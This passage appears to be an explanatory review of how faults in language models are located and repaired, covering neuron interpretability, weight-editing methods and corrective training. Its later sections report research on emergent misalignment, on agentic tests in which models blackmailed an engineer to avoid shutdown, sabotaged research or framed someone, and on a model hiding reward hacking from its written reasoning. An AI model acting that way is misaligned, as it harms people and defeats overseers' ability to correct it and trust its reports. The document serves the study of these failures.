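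His colleagues provided more systematic tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with unrelated roles, including one for Colorado that occasionally relates to tornadoes.

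In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

If these results hold up, they will make some side effects much easier to predict. A repairer could read a description of a neuron before changing it and test the behaviours listed there. Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller networks cover broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Changing that neuron would still have side effects, but they would involve other kinds of car, which a repairer would think to check.

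A readable neuron can still serve several purposes. Shone and Dunlap describe one that adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes a single concept, but changing it to correct an answer about the software could also affect answers about the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap still usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though the neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This could be because the model spreads the fact over many neurons, because other neurons compensate for the changed ones, or both. Knowing what each neuron represents is not enough to predict how the rest of the network will respond when that neuron changes.

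The number of neurons involved also grows with the model. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in their model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. A repairer may therefore have far more neurons to check in a larger model, even if they are easier to read.

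### Using located neurons as targets

In some recent experiments, researchers have also changed the neurons they located. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built a system that traces which neurons contribute to a behaviour, and found that about 100 were enough to control one behaviour they tested. That is few enough to inspect by hand, and about as many as there are cells in Thompson's circuit.

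Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered models by adding a chosen neuron's output to the residual stream while the model ran. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and steered behaviour about as well as methods that require extra training. This is better evidence than Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating part of a model helps in choosing what to change. But steering only has to push a behaviour in the desired direction, whereas a targeted repair must also leave other behaviour unchanged. A fairer test of repair would change the located neurons in one copy of a model and an equal number of other neurons in another, then compare the remaining fault and the side effects.

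A fault is easier to find when an earlier version of the model is available. Shone and Dunlap took models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden faults, and compared each neuron with its counterpart from before that training. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Thompson and Layzell had got their best clue to the tone circuit in a similar way, from one of its ancestors. The method is less useful for a fault that arose gradually during the original training, because nearly every neuron will have changed over the same period.

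Researchers can also use neurons to check a repair. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Questioning the models alone might not have revealed this, because their wrong answers would look the same whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

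In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts, and was giving more attention to finding the causes of particular unwanted actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision. Researchers can answer either question without identifying a neuron to change.

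## Editing single facts in a model's weights, 2022 to 2026

ROME, the weight-editing method that Hase and colleagues used to make GPT-J give false answers, works well on a single short fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Problems arise when other facts depend on the edited one, and when many edits are made in sequence.

### A layer as a memory

A layer's neurons together add Wk to the residual stream, where k is the list of their activations and each column of W is the fixed list of numbers that one neuron's activation multiplies. ROME, the editing method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), treats W as a memory that turns a key k, which stands for a subject, into a value Wk, which carries facts about that subject.

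A memory with two neurons and one output number shows why facts interfere. If W is (2, 5), the key (1, 0) gives 2, the key (0, 1) gives 5, and the key (0.6, 0.8) gives 5.2. The third value comes from the same two weights as the others, so changing the first weight to alter the value for (1, 0) also alters the value for (0.6, 0.8).

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Run the model on texts that end with "Space Needle", read the activations at the last token of the name, and average them over 50 random openings. This average is the key k.
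2. Use gradient descent to find an output for the layer that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages outputs that would also change how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The result is the new value.
3. Calculate a change Δ to W that makes k produce the new value.

Only the third step changes the weights.

### Deriving the edit, and how much of it leaks

Let r be the wanted change, the new value minus the old value Wk. The edit must satisfy Δk = r, and a great many tables Δ do so. ROME picks the one that disturbs other keys least, by minimising the total squared change in their outputs, Σ|Δkᵢ|². If C is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over those keys, each row δ of Δ contributes δCδᵀ to this total. Minimising it while holding δk at the required number makes δ proportional to kᵀC⁻¹, and the condition Δk = r sets the scale:

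Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

Multiplying Δ by some other key k′ gives the side effect on that key:

Δk′ = r × (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit also changes the output for every other key by the same r, multiplied by a single number, so the side effect is a fraction of the new fact rather than random noise. If the edit moves one Seattle tower to Paris, the model's location for another Seattle tower may also shift towards Paris.

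Suppose k is (1, 0) and k′ is (0.6, 0.8). If C is the identity matrix I, which favours no direction, the formula gives 0.6, so 60% of the edit leaks to k′. If k′ then appears nine more times in the sample, C = I + 9k′k′ᵀ. The numerator falls to 0.06 and the denominator to 0.676, so about 9% of the edit leaks.

This protection has a price, which a third key, k″ = (0.8, −0.6), makes visible:

| Protection given to k′ | Share of the edit that reaches k′ | Share that reaches k″ |
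|---|---|---|
| None in particular (C = I) | 60% | 80% |
| Nine extra appearances in C | 9% | 118% |
| Complete | 0% | 125% |

The key k equals 0.6k′ + 0.8k″, and the edit has to produce all of r at k, so k″ has to supply whatever k′ no longer contributes. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so an edit can usually be made along directions that few facts depend on, but whoever makes it has to know which directions those are.

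ROME did well when Meng and colleagues tested edits one at a time. Their test set, CounterFact, consists of false facts to insert into a model. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and tested each edit separately. The edited model preferred the new answer in 100% of cases and in 96.4% of paraphrased questions. On questions about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still true, it preferred the true answer in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary training of a single layer on the new fact lowered that figure to 40.4%.

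One edit with ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit, whereas models edited with two rival methods described him as a medical scientist. But the ROME-edited model also credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME demands that the edited key produce exactly the new value. With thousands of edits, such demands can conflict or require very large changes. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, settles for a compromise between old and new facts. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the wanted changes as the columns of R, the edit is

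Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is an average version of C multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old facts count. For the single edit above, with C₀ = I, MEMIT would deliver half of r at k and leak 30% to k′. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J, and each contributes a roughly equal part of the change.

The authors gave GPT-J 10,000 true facts from a question-answering collection called zsRE:

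| Version of GPT-J | Correct on the 10,000 facts | Correct on unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary training on the facts | 69.6% | 24.1% |
| MEMIT, all at once | 96.7% | 26.6% |

Repeated use of ROME left the model worse on the very facts it was supposed to learn.

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes protection further. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions those keys do not use, and confines the change Δ to those directions. It does this by multiplying Δ by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, where K₀ holds the collected keys. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for every collected fact is unchanged. The last row of the leakage table shows this case.

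In practice the protection is only approximate. Real keys use nearly every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues counted a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the keys use it, was no more than 0.01. The proof also doesn't cover facts outside the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, against 65.7% with MEMIT. Although the method is designed to prevent side effects, the model's score on neighbouring facts fell considerably, from 89.5% to 67.9%. With MEMIT it fell to 51.6%.

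### Facts that ought to follow from an edit

A fact seldom stands alone. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked what else should change, or stay the same, when an edit succeeds. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Question | What the edited model should answer |
|---|---|
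| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| What do Prince's siblings do? | Carminowe's profession now belongs in the answer |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe now belongs in the answer |
| Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, since this is Prince's full name |
| Which other siblings does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

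They wrote such questions for 2,000 recent facts and for 2,000 invented changes, half of them about popular subjects. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the necessary facts were already in the model. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and method. Accuracy was at least 87% on questions that used another name for the subject. On GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the main models, ROME scored 26.5% on facts that follow by logic, such as the first question in the table, and 37.6% on facts about the same subject that should have stayed the same, such as Prince's mother.

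The way ROME chooses its key probably explains much of this. It averages over random openings, so the key represents the subject and not the question. An edit to Prince's siblings should therefore add nearly all of r when someone asks about his mother, and only the search for a suitable value can stop the edit from changing that answer too. Carminowe has a different key, so a question about him is affected only by the part of r that leaks to other keys. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME works in one direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the model's answer when it is asked for Seattle's famous landmark.

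An edit should change the facts it implies but leave neighbouring facts alone. Reducing leakage in general would not achieve this, because the formula spreads an edit according to the similarity between keys, which is a poor guide to whether one fact implies another. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations.

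Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failed tests of ROME on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. In 45% of them the model gave no real answer, writing something like "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong or irrelevant one. The model gave its old answer in only 20.5%.

Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. A model can evidently infer some things from a fact in its prompt that it does not infer from the same fact written into one layer. But the fact has to be in the prompt every time.

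### How often an edit really works

Early reports that edits succeeded nearly 100% of the time depended on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers, and then asked the questions again as an ordinary user might. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

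Yang and colleagues traced the difference to four habits in earlier tests:

- The test question had the same wording as the edit, with no instructions or other text around it.
- If the answer had several tokens, the tester supplied the correct earlier tokens before asking for the next one, so one mistake could not lead to another.
- The tester cut the output off at the length of the correct answer.
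- An answer that was partly right earned partial credit.

The third habit hid many failed edits. After an edit about when April Fools' Day ends, one model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that checks only the first two words marks this as correct. On Llama 3, letting the edited model finish its answer lowered ROME's success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%. The libtiff tests used with GenProg had a similar gap, which let faulty repairs pass.

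The 38.5% average makes the best-known methods look worse than they are. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while two methods that store edits in added modules scored 21.6% and 1.2%. Some of the failures were also mild. One model correctly answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then kept repeating the name. A user would still have learned the answer, but the edit had damaged the model's ability to end a sentence, a side effect that the older tests could not detect.

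### Collapse after many edits

The owner of a model in use will want to correct many facts, perhaps at different times, and a later edit can undo an earlier one. Take the two-neuron memory again, with C = I, and suppose the first edit should raise the output for k = (1, 0) by 1. ROME adds (1, 0) to the weights. The second edit should lower the output for k′ = (0.6, 0.8) to 1 below its original level. The first edit has already raised that output by 0.6, so ROME must lower it by 1.6, and adds −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (−0.96, −1.28). The two edits add up to (0.04, −1.28), which leaves the output for k only 0.04 above its original level instead of the intended 1.

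The change (1, −2) would have satisfied both requests. A method that handles both together finds it, but ROME cannot, because it has no record of the first key when it makes the second edit.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as edits accumulated in GPT-J, the model lost facts that earlier edits had inserted, and its scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily. ROME forgot almost three times as many of the inserted facts as MEMIT. Yang and colleagues judged both methods by a stricter standard. After 1,000 edits in sequence with either method, the three models they tested answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly.

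Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the cause in the weights themselves. Any table of weights can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the key extends in the direction b, multiplies the result by σ, and outputs it in the direction a. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the weights of Llama 3 8B from only the dominant parts, those with the largest σ, whose values made up 5% of the total of all σ values. The rebuilt model recovered about 63% of the original score on a set of language tests. Guessing would account for some of that score, since most of the tests offer only two or three answers.

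A second, more convincing experiment divided the parts into ten groups by size and added random changes of equal total strength to one group at a time. Changes to the largest parts sharply reduced the model's scores, while changes to the smallest had little or no effect.

They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. For the first ten rounds, the edits worked and the model's general abilities held steady. Both then declined rapidly and were almost gone by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original positions. This supports the idea that edits destroy a model by damaging the directions it relies on most, though the timing doesn't match perfectly. An overall measure of similarity between the old and new dominant parts fell sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing, so it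 would make a poor early warning.

An owner who checked the model after each of the first few rounds would have found nothing wrong. AlphaEdit delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the original paper's main results at 2,000 edits. With further edits, performance held up to 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. Long series of edits also damaged general abilities and changed which requests the models refused, although the edits concerned only facts.

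### Keeping the damage from accumulating

Zhang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a filter called REVIVE, which works with any method that calculates a change to the weights. It breaks each proposed change into pieces, one for every pairing of an input direction with an output direction from the original weights. It discards every piece in which either direction is dominant and applies the rest. Unlike AlphaEdit, which protects the keys of a sample of facts, REVIVE protects the strongest directions in the weights, regardless of which facts depend on them.

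With this filter, MEMIT still gave the right answer for 83.45% of zsRE edits to Llama 3 after 10,000 edits in 100 rounds. Without it, MEMIT broke down quickly. Zhang and colleagues also tested REVIVE with up to 20,000 edits. REVIVE's success fits their explanation of the collapse but does not prove it, because discarding pieces also makes every change smaller, which might help by itself.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed on Llama 3 after about 2,000 edits made one at a time. Making all the edits in one batch still worked with 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit had also lasted longer for Suresh and Hariharan, who edited in batches of 100. Edits that arrive one by one therefore need not ruin the model if each update leads to the same weights as one large batch would.

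They derived a rule that does this. With equal weight on old and new facts, it can be written as

new W = W + (v − Wk) kᵀA⁻¹

where k and v are the key and value for the new fact, and A is C₀ plus kkᵀ for every edit so far, including the new one. Two features matter. The table A keeps a record of all earlier keys, so a new edit avoids disturbing them. The term v − Wk allows for whatever earlier edits have already done to the output for this key. In the two-neuron example, an exact version of the rule would make (0, −2) the second change, and so arrive at (1, −2).

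Liu and colleagues also calculated a worst-case limit on how large the weights could grow. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits, so going from 1,000 edits to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. If the method records earlier keys but lacks the second feature, the limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of edits, and the same increase in edits raises it by about 29%. With the full rule, the limit does not depend on the number of edits.

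They made 10,000 single edits to the model Qwen3-8B, using MEMIT with the new rule:

| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Gives it to a paraphrased question | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Keeps its answers on facts outside the edit | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The first and last rows show that the rule largely prevents accumulated damage. The owner must keep a copy of the original weights, because the rule measures every wanted change against them. The result matches batch editing exactly only when a single layer is edited, or several layers are edited independently. When an edit to one layer alters the keys of the next, as in MEMIT's usual form, the results can differ, though Liu and colleagues found that the rule still performed well.

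Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, also avoid growth, but they do so by multiplying the weights by a matrix that only rotates or reflects the outputs, instead of adding a change. This keeps the overall size of the weights exactly the same after any number of edits, and the edited models kept about 96% of their general abilities. But constant size doesn't by itself protect any fact, since a random rotation would also preserve the size while scrambling every output. To protect old facts, the rotation must barely move the old values, which involves the same compromise between old and new facts as in MEMIT.

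### What better arithmetic leaves unsolved

The third row of the table for Qwen3-8B is poor from the start. Liu and colleagues' detailed results begin at 1,000 edits, so they don't show how quickly the model reached 11.3%. Other work suggests that a repairer can reduce this kind of side effect, but with a trade-off.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, used corrective training instead of weight editing, but restricted it to one table of weights in one layer. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, a strong existing version of this approach gave the new answer 99.8% of the time but kept only 1.9% of the answers that should have stayed the same. Their version stops raising the probability of the new answer once it reaches 85%, and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other words. It kept 44.8% of the other answers and was just as successful on the edited questions, but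 its success with paraphrases was 47.4%, compared with 55.8% for the existing version. On a second model it improved both paraphrase success and the share of other answers kept, so the trade-off isn't fixed, but that share was still only 29.5%.

Ripple effects also remain a problem. Liu and colleagues' rule produces the same weights as a batch edit, and a batch edit contains no information about what follows from a fact unless someone adds each implication as a separate edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to address this problem.

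These methods also work only on faults tied to an identifiable key. For a wrong capital city, the key comes from the last token of the country's name. *CounterMoral* (2026) extends this approach to moral judgements by taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action. A habit of flattering the user has no such phrase, because it can appear in a conversation about anything. An edit to one key would change the model's behaviour at other keys only to the extent that they overlap with it.

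Reproducing training text is something between recalling a fact and following a habit. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, found 634 passages that the model OLMo-7B would continue almost word for word from the preceding text. For each passage, they located neurons that pushed the model towards the next word. They changed only these neurons' output vectors, the lists of numbers they add to the model's residual stream, because silencing a neuron would have removed everything it contributed. They made at most five such changes per passage. When they then generated 21 continuations of each passage in different ways, at least one still reproduced the text for 24.5% of the passages. The figure for the closest earlier method was 32%, and that method needed about 75 times as many changes. Hakimi and colleagues tested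 each passage only from its original opening, and do not claim to have removed the underlying information.

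## Training a fault out of a language model, 2022 to 2026

A habit such as flattery has no single key for a weight editor to change, so developers usually turn to corrective training. They choose the examples or rewards but have much less control over how far the change spreads. In some experiments, training on one narrow task altered a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In others, training against a broad fault removed it only in situations that closely resembled the training examples.

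### What the examples leave open

A model with two weights is enough to show why this is hard to control. Suppose it multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results, and both weights start at 1. The input (1, 1) correctly gives 2, but (1, 0) gives 1 when it should give 0.

Training on the faulty input alone lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 1, because the second weight doesn't affect the output for that input. This removes the fault, but (1, 1) now gives 1 instead of 2. Training on the two inputs together would produce weights of 0 and 2, which give the right output for both.

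Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, explains that training a network on a new task optimises only the new objective, so nothing preserves its performance on old tasks. The simplest remedy is to mix stored examples of the old tasks into the new training. Erden objects that the store must keep growing as the system learns. This remedy also protects only behaviours for which someone has kept examples. Forgetting can still be modest in a large model, as it was when Meng's group gave GPT-J ordinary training on 10,000 facts.

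The two-weight model has another problem that is harder to notice. Any model whose first weight is 0 handles the faulty input correctly, whatever its second weight is. The training example therefore doesn't determine how the repaired model should treat other inputs, which in this case depended on the second weight's starting value.

Real language models also generalise differently from the same training data, depending on what they learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. One set explained it as a preference for affordable things, and the other as a preference for American things. Both copies then trained on identical chats that expressed preferences consistent with either reason, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured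 cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

### Insecure code and unrelated misbehaviour

In the best-known case of training that spread too far, researchers deliberately put a fault into a model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply consisting only of code with an undisclosed security hole. On new requests, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected.

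They then asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o graded the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some gave violent or illegal advice, praised Nazi ideology, or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, but weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues, who first reported this in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

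Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out what in the training caused the misbehaviour. Training on secure code did not cause it. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The most informative comparison kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that users asked for code with security holes, for example for teaching. This did not cause similar misbehaviour either. They suspect that the misbehaviour depends on the intent the examples imply, since a flawed program helps a student who asked for one to study, but not someone who wanted a working program and wasn't told about the flaws.

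To make another dataset, which contained only numbers, they instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue 14,927 number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and trained other copies of the model on the results. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained copies also gave misaligned answers, especially to questions formatted like the training data.

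The format of the request also affected the insecure-code models. Some that had seemed normal when questioned in the ordinary way showed misalignment when asked to answer in the form of Python code. A developer who tests a model only with plain questions could therefore miss a side effect that appears when a customer asks for code.

Stopping the training before the fault appeared would have left the model worse at the coding task. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, misaligned answers became more likely in the insecure-code runs than in the secure-code runs after about 40 steps, and performance on the coding task kept improving after that point.

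These were short tests of what models write, and Betley and colleagues caution that the tests may not predict harm in practice. But many companies train models further for a narrow job, and a company that checked only that job would have considered this training a success.

### A shared feature and a quick reversal

In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked inside GPT-4o for the cause. They trained each copy of the model to give wrong answers in one area. A copy trained to give bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

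The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features, and found one that grew much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. In ordinary internet text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, including war criminals and fictional villains. They named it the "misaligned persona". Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, though some were incoherent or stopped abruptly. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but only partly suppressed it in one trained on bad legal information, so something else must have contributed to the fault in the legal model.

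This finding helps to explain why the effects of the training spread. The model had already learned to represent a certain kind of speaker, and strengthening that representation makes insecure code and many other kinds of bad behaviour more likely. In the terms used for circuits, these behaviours are not in separate modules. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after further training and similarly found that the training had reused functions the neurons acquired in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

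Corrections can spread in the same way. OpenAI's researchers trained the insecure-code model on secure code, and after 30 steps, using 120 examples, it gave no misaligned answers to their test questions. Betley and colleagues cite work from the same project in which harmless examples from a different subject also greatly reduced misalignment.

Other faults may not be as easy to repair. Training only had to undo a recent change in the insecure-code model, which had behaved well shortly before. A model whose fault formed gradually during its original training may have no well-behaved earlier state close to its current one. Even when a repaired model gives no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, it may still give them when it answers in code.

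### Ten thousand good examples with little effect

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models from several companies, including Anthropic's own Claude, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests where they worked as agents with access to tools such as email. In one test, a model learned that an engineer was having an affair and was about to shut it down, and some models responded with blackmail.

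In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to train out this misconduct. They averaged its rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Their first attempt was to generate many scenarios similar to the tests and train Claude Sonnet 4 on replies that avoided the misconduct.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
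|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row represents about 10,000 transcripts in which the model acts correctly in a situation very like the test. In many of them, the model did its assigned work and ignored the opportunity to do wrong. The researchers then generated new replies with added instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new replies, the model took the same kind of action but discussed why it was right, and training on them reduced misconduct much further.

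The larger set of scenarios repaired the model's behaviour on this test, but training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as risky because the test can no longer reliably detect the fault, most of which remains. Results from Anthropic's released models support this view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios of this kind and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

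The advice data in the last row worked better. In these conversations the user has the dilemma and Claude only advises, so they look very little like the test. Training on them achieved the same result as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model did best in the audits.

The effect of the training depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly lower than without the training.

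### Treating the symptom or the cause

Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). But they thought the blackmail was a symptom of something broader, so they looked for the cause.

Researchers concluded that Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent because nearly all of its training in harmless behaviour had consisted of chats without tools, not because some part of the training had rewarded bad conduct. When the model worked as an agent, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In one test, misconduct was considerably more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

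Based on this diagnosis, the researchers tried repairs that did not involve blackmail. They wrote documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and trained a model on them before its chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Gains from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to existing harmlessness exercises that did not require them, and the model then improved faster on the misconduct tests.

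Li and colleagues got an even larger effect by combining explanations with examples. They trained two Qwen models first on documents explaining the intended behaviour and the reasons for it, then on short conversations demonstrating it. In similar tests, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone reduced it nearly as much. The advantage of adding the documents may shrink with more data, since one of the models did about as well without them when it was trained on enough examples that included written reasoning.

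Both groups trained the model on the documents before teaching it to hold conversations. The owner of a finished model would have to return to an earlier version to do the same, so the method is partly retraining.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also remove the evidence of a fault without removing the fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without properly doing the task) to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

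| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning does not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement. Signs in the solutions suggest that the number of shortcuts rose by 26%. If so, the number of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

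A model can lower a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, but only the second option let it keep the reward that the shortcuts earned. GenProg's patches passed weak tests in much the same way. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since the reward may have encouraged them anyway.

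Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why. But the reasoning may become less informative even if nothing in training discourages openness. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a developer who checks a repair by reading what the model wrote will learn less than before.

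### What affects how far training spreads

Several of these experiments kept the replies the same, or nearly so, and changed only the text in front of them. The usual training loss partly explains why this matters. For each token in a reply, it pushes the token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. If a user has asked for insecure code, the model might give a token in a flawed line a probability of 0.9, so the push is only 0.1. If the user wanted working code, the probability might be 0.2 and the push 0.8. Training therefore pushes the weights harder toward producing the flaw when the prompt doesn't account for it.

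Deleting an instruction before training has the same effect. The evil number sequences were likely under an instruction to be evil, and less likely without it. Kutasov and colleagues used this method for good when they deleted their instructions about honesty. They also found that putting a bad instruction before good replies could strengthen a correction. One such instruction told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and training on highly ethical replies to it lowered misconduct further, presumably because those replies were so unlikely in that context.

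The formula gives how strongly training pushes the model to change, but not what form the change will take. Gradient descent could add a separate habit of writing insecure code or strengthen a general persona. Which happens depends on what the model has already learned and what else is in the training data.

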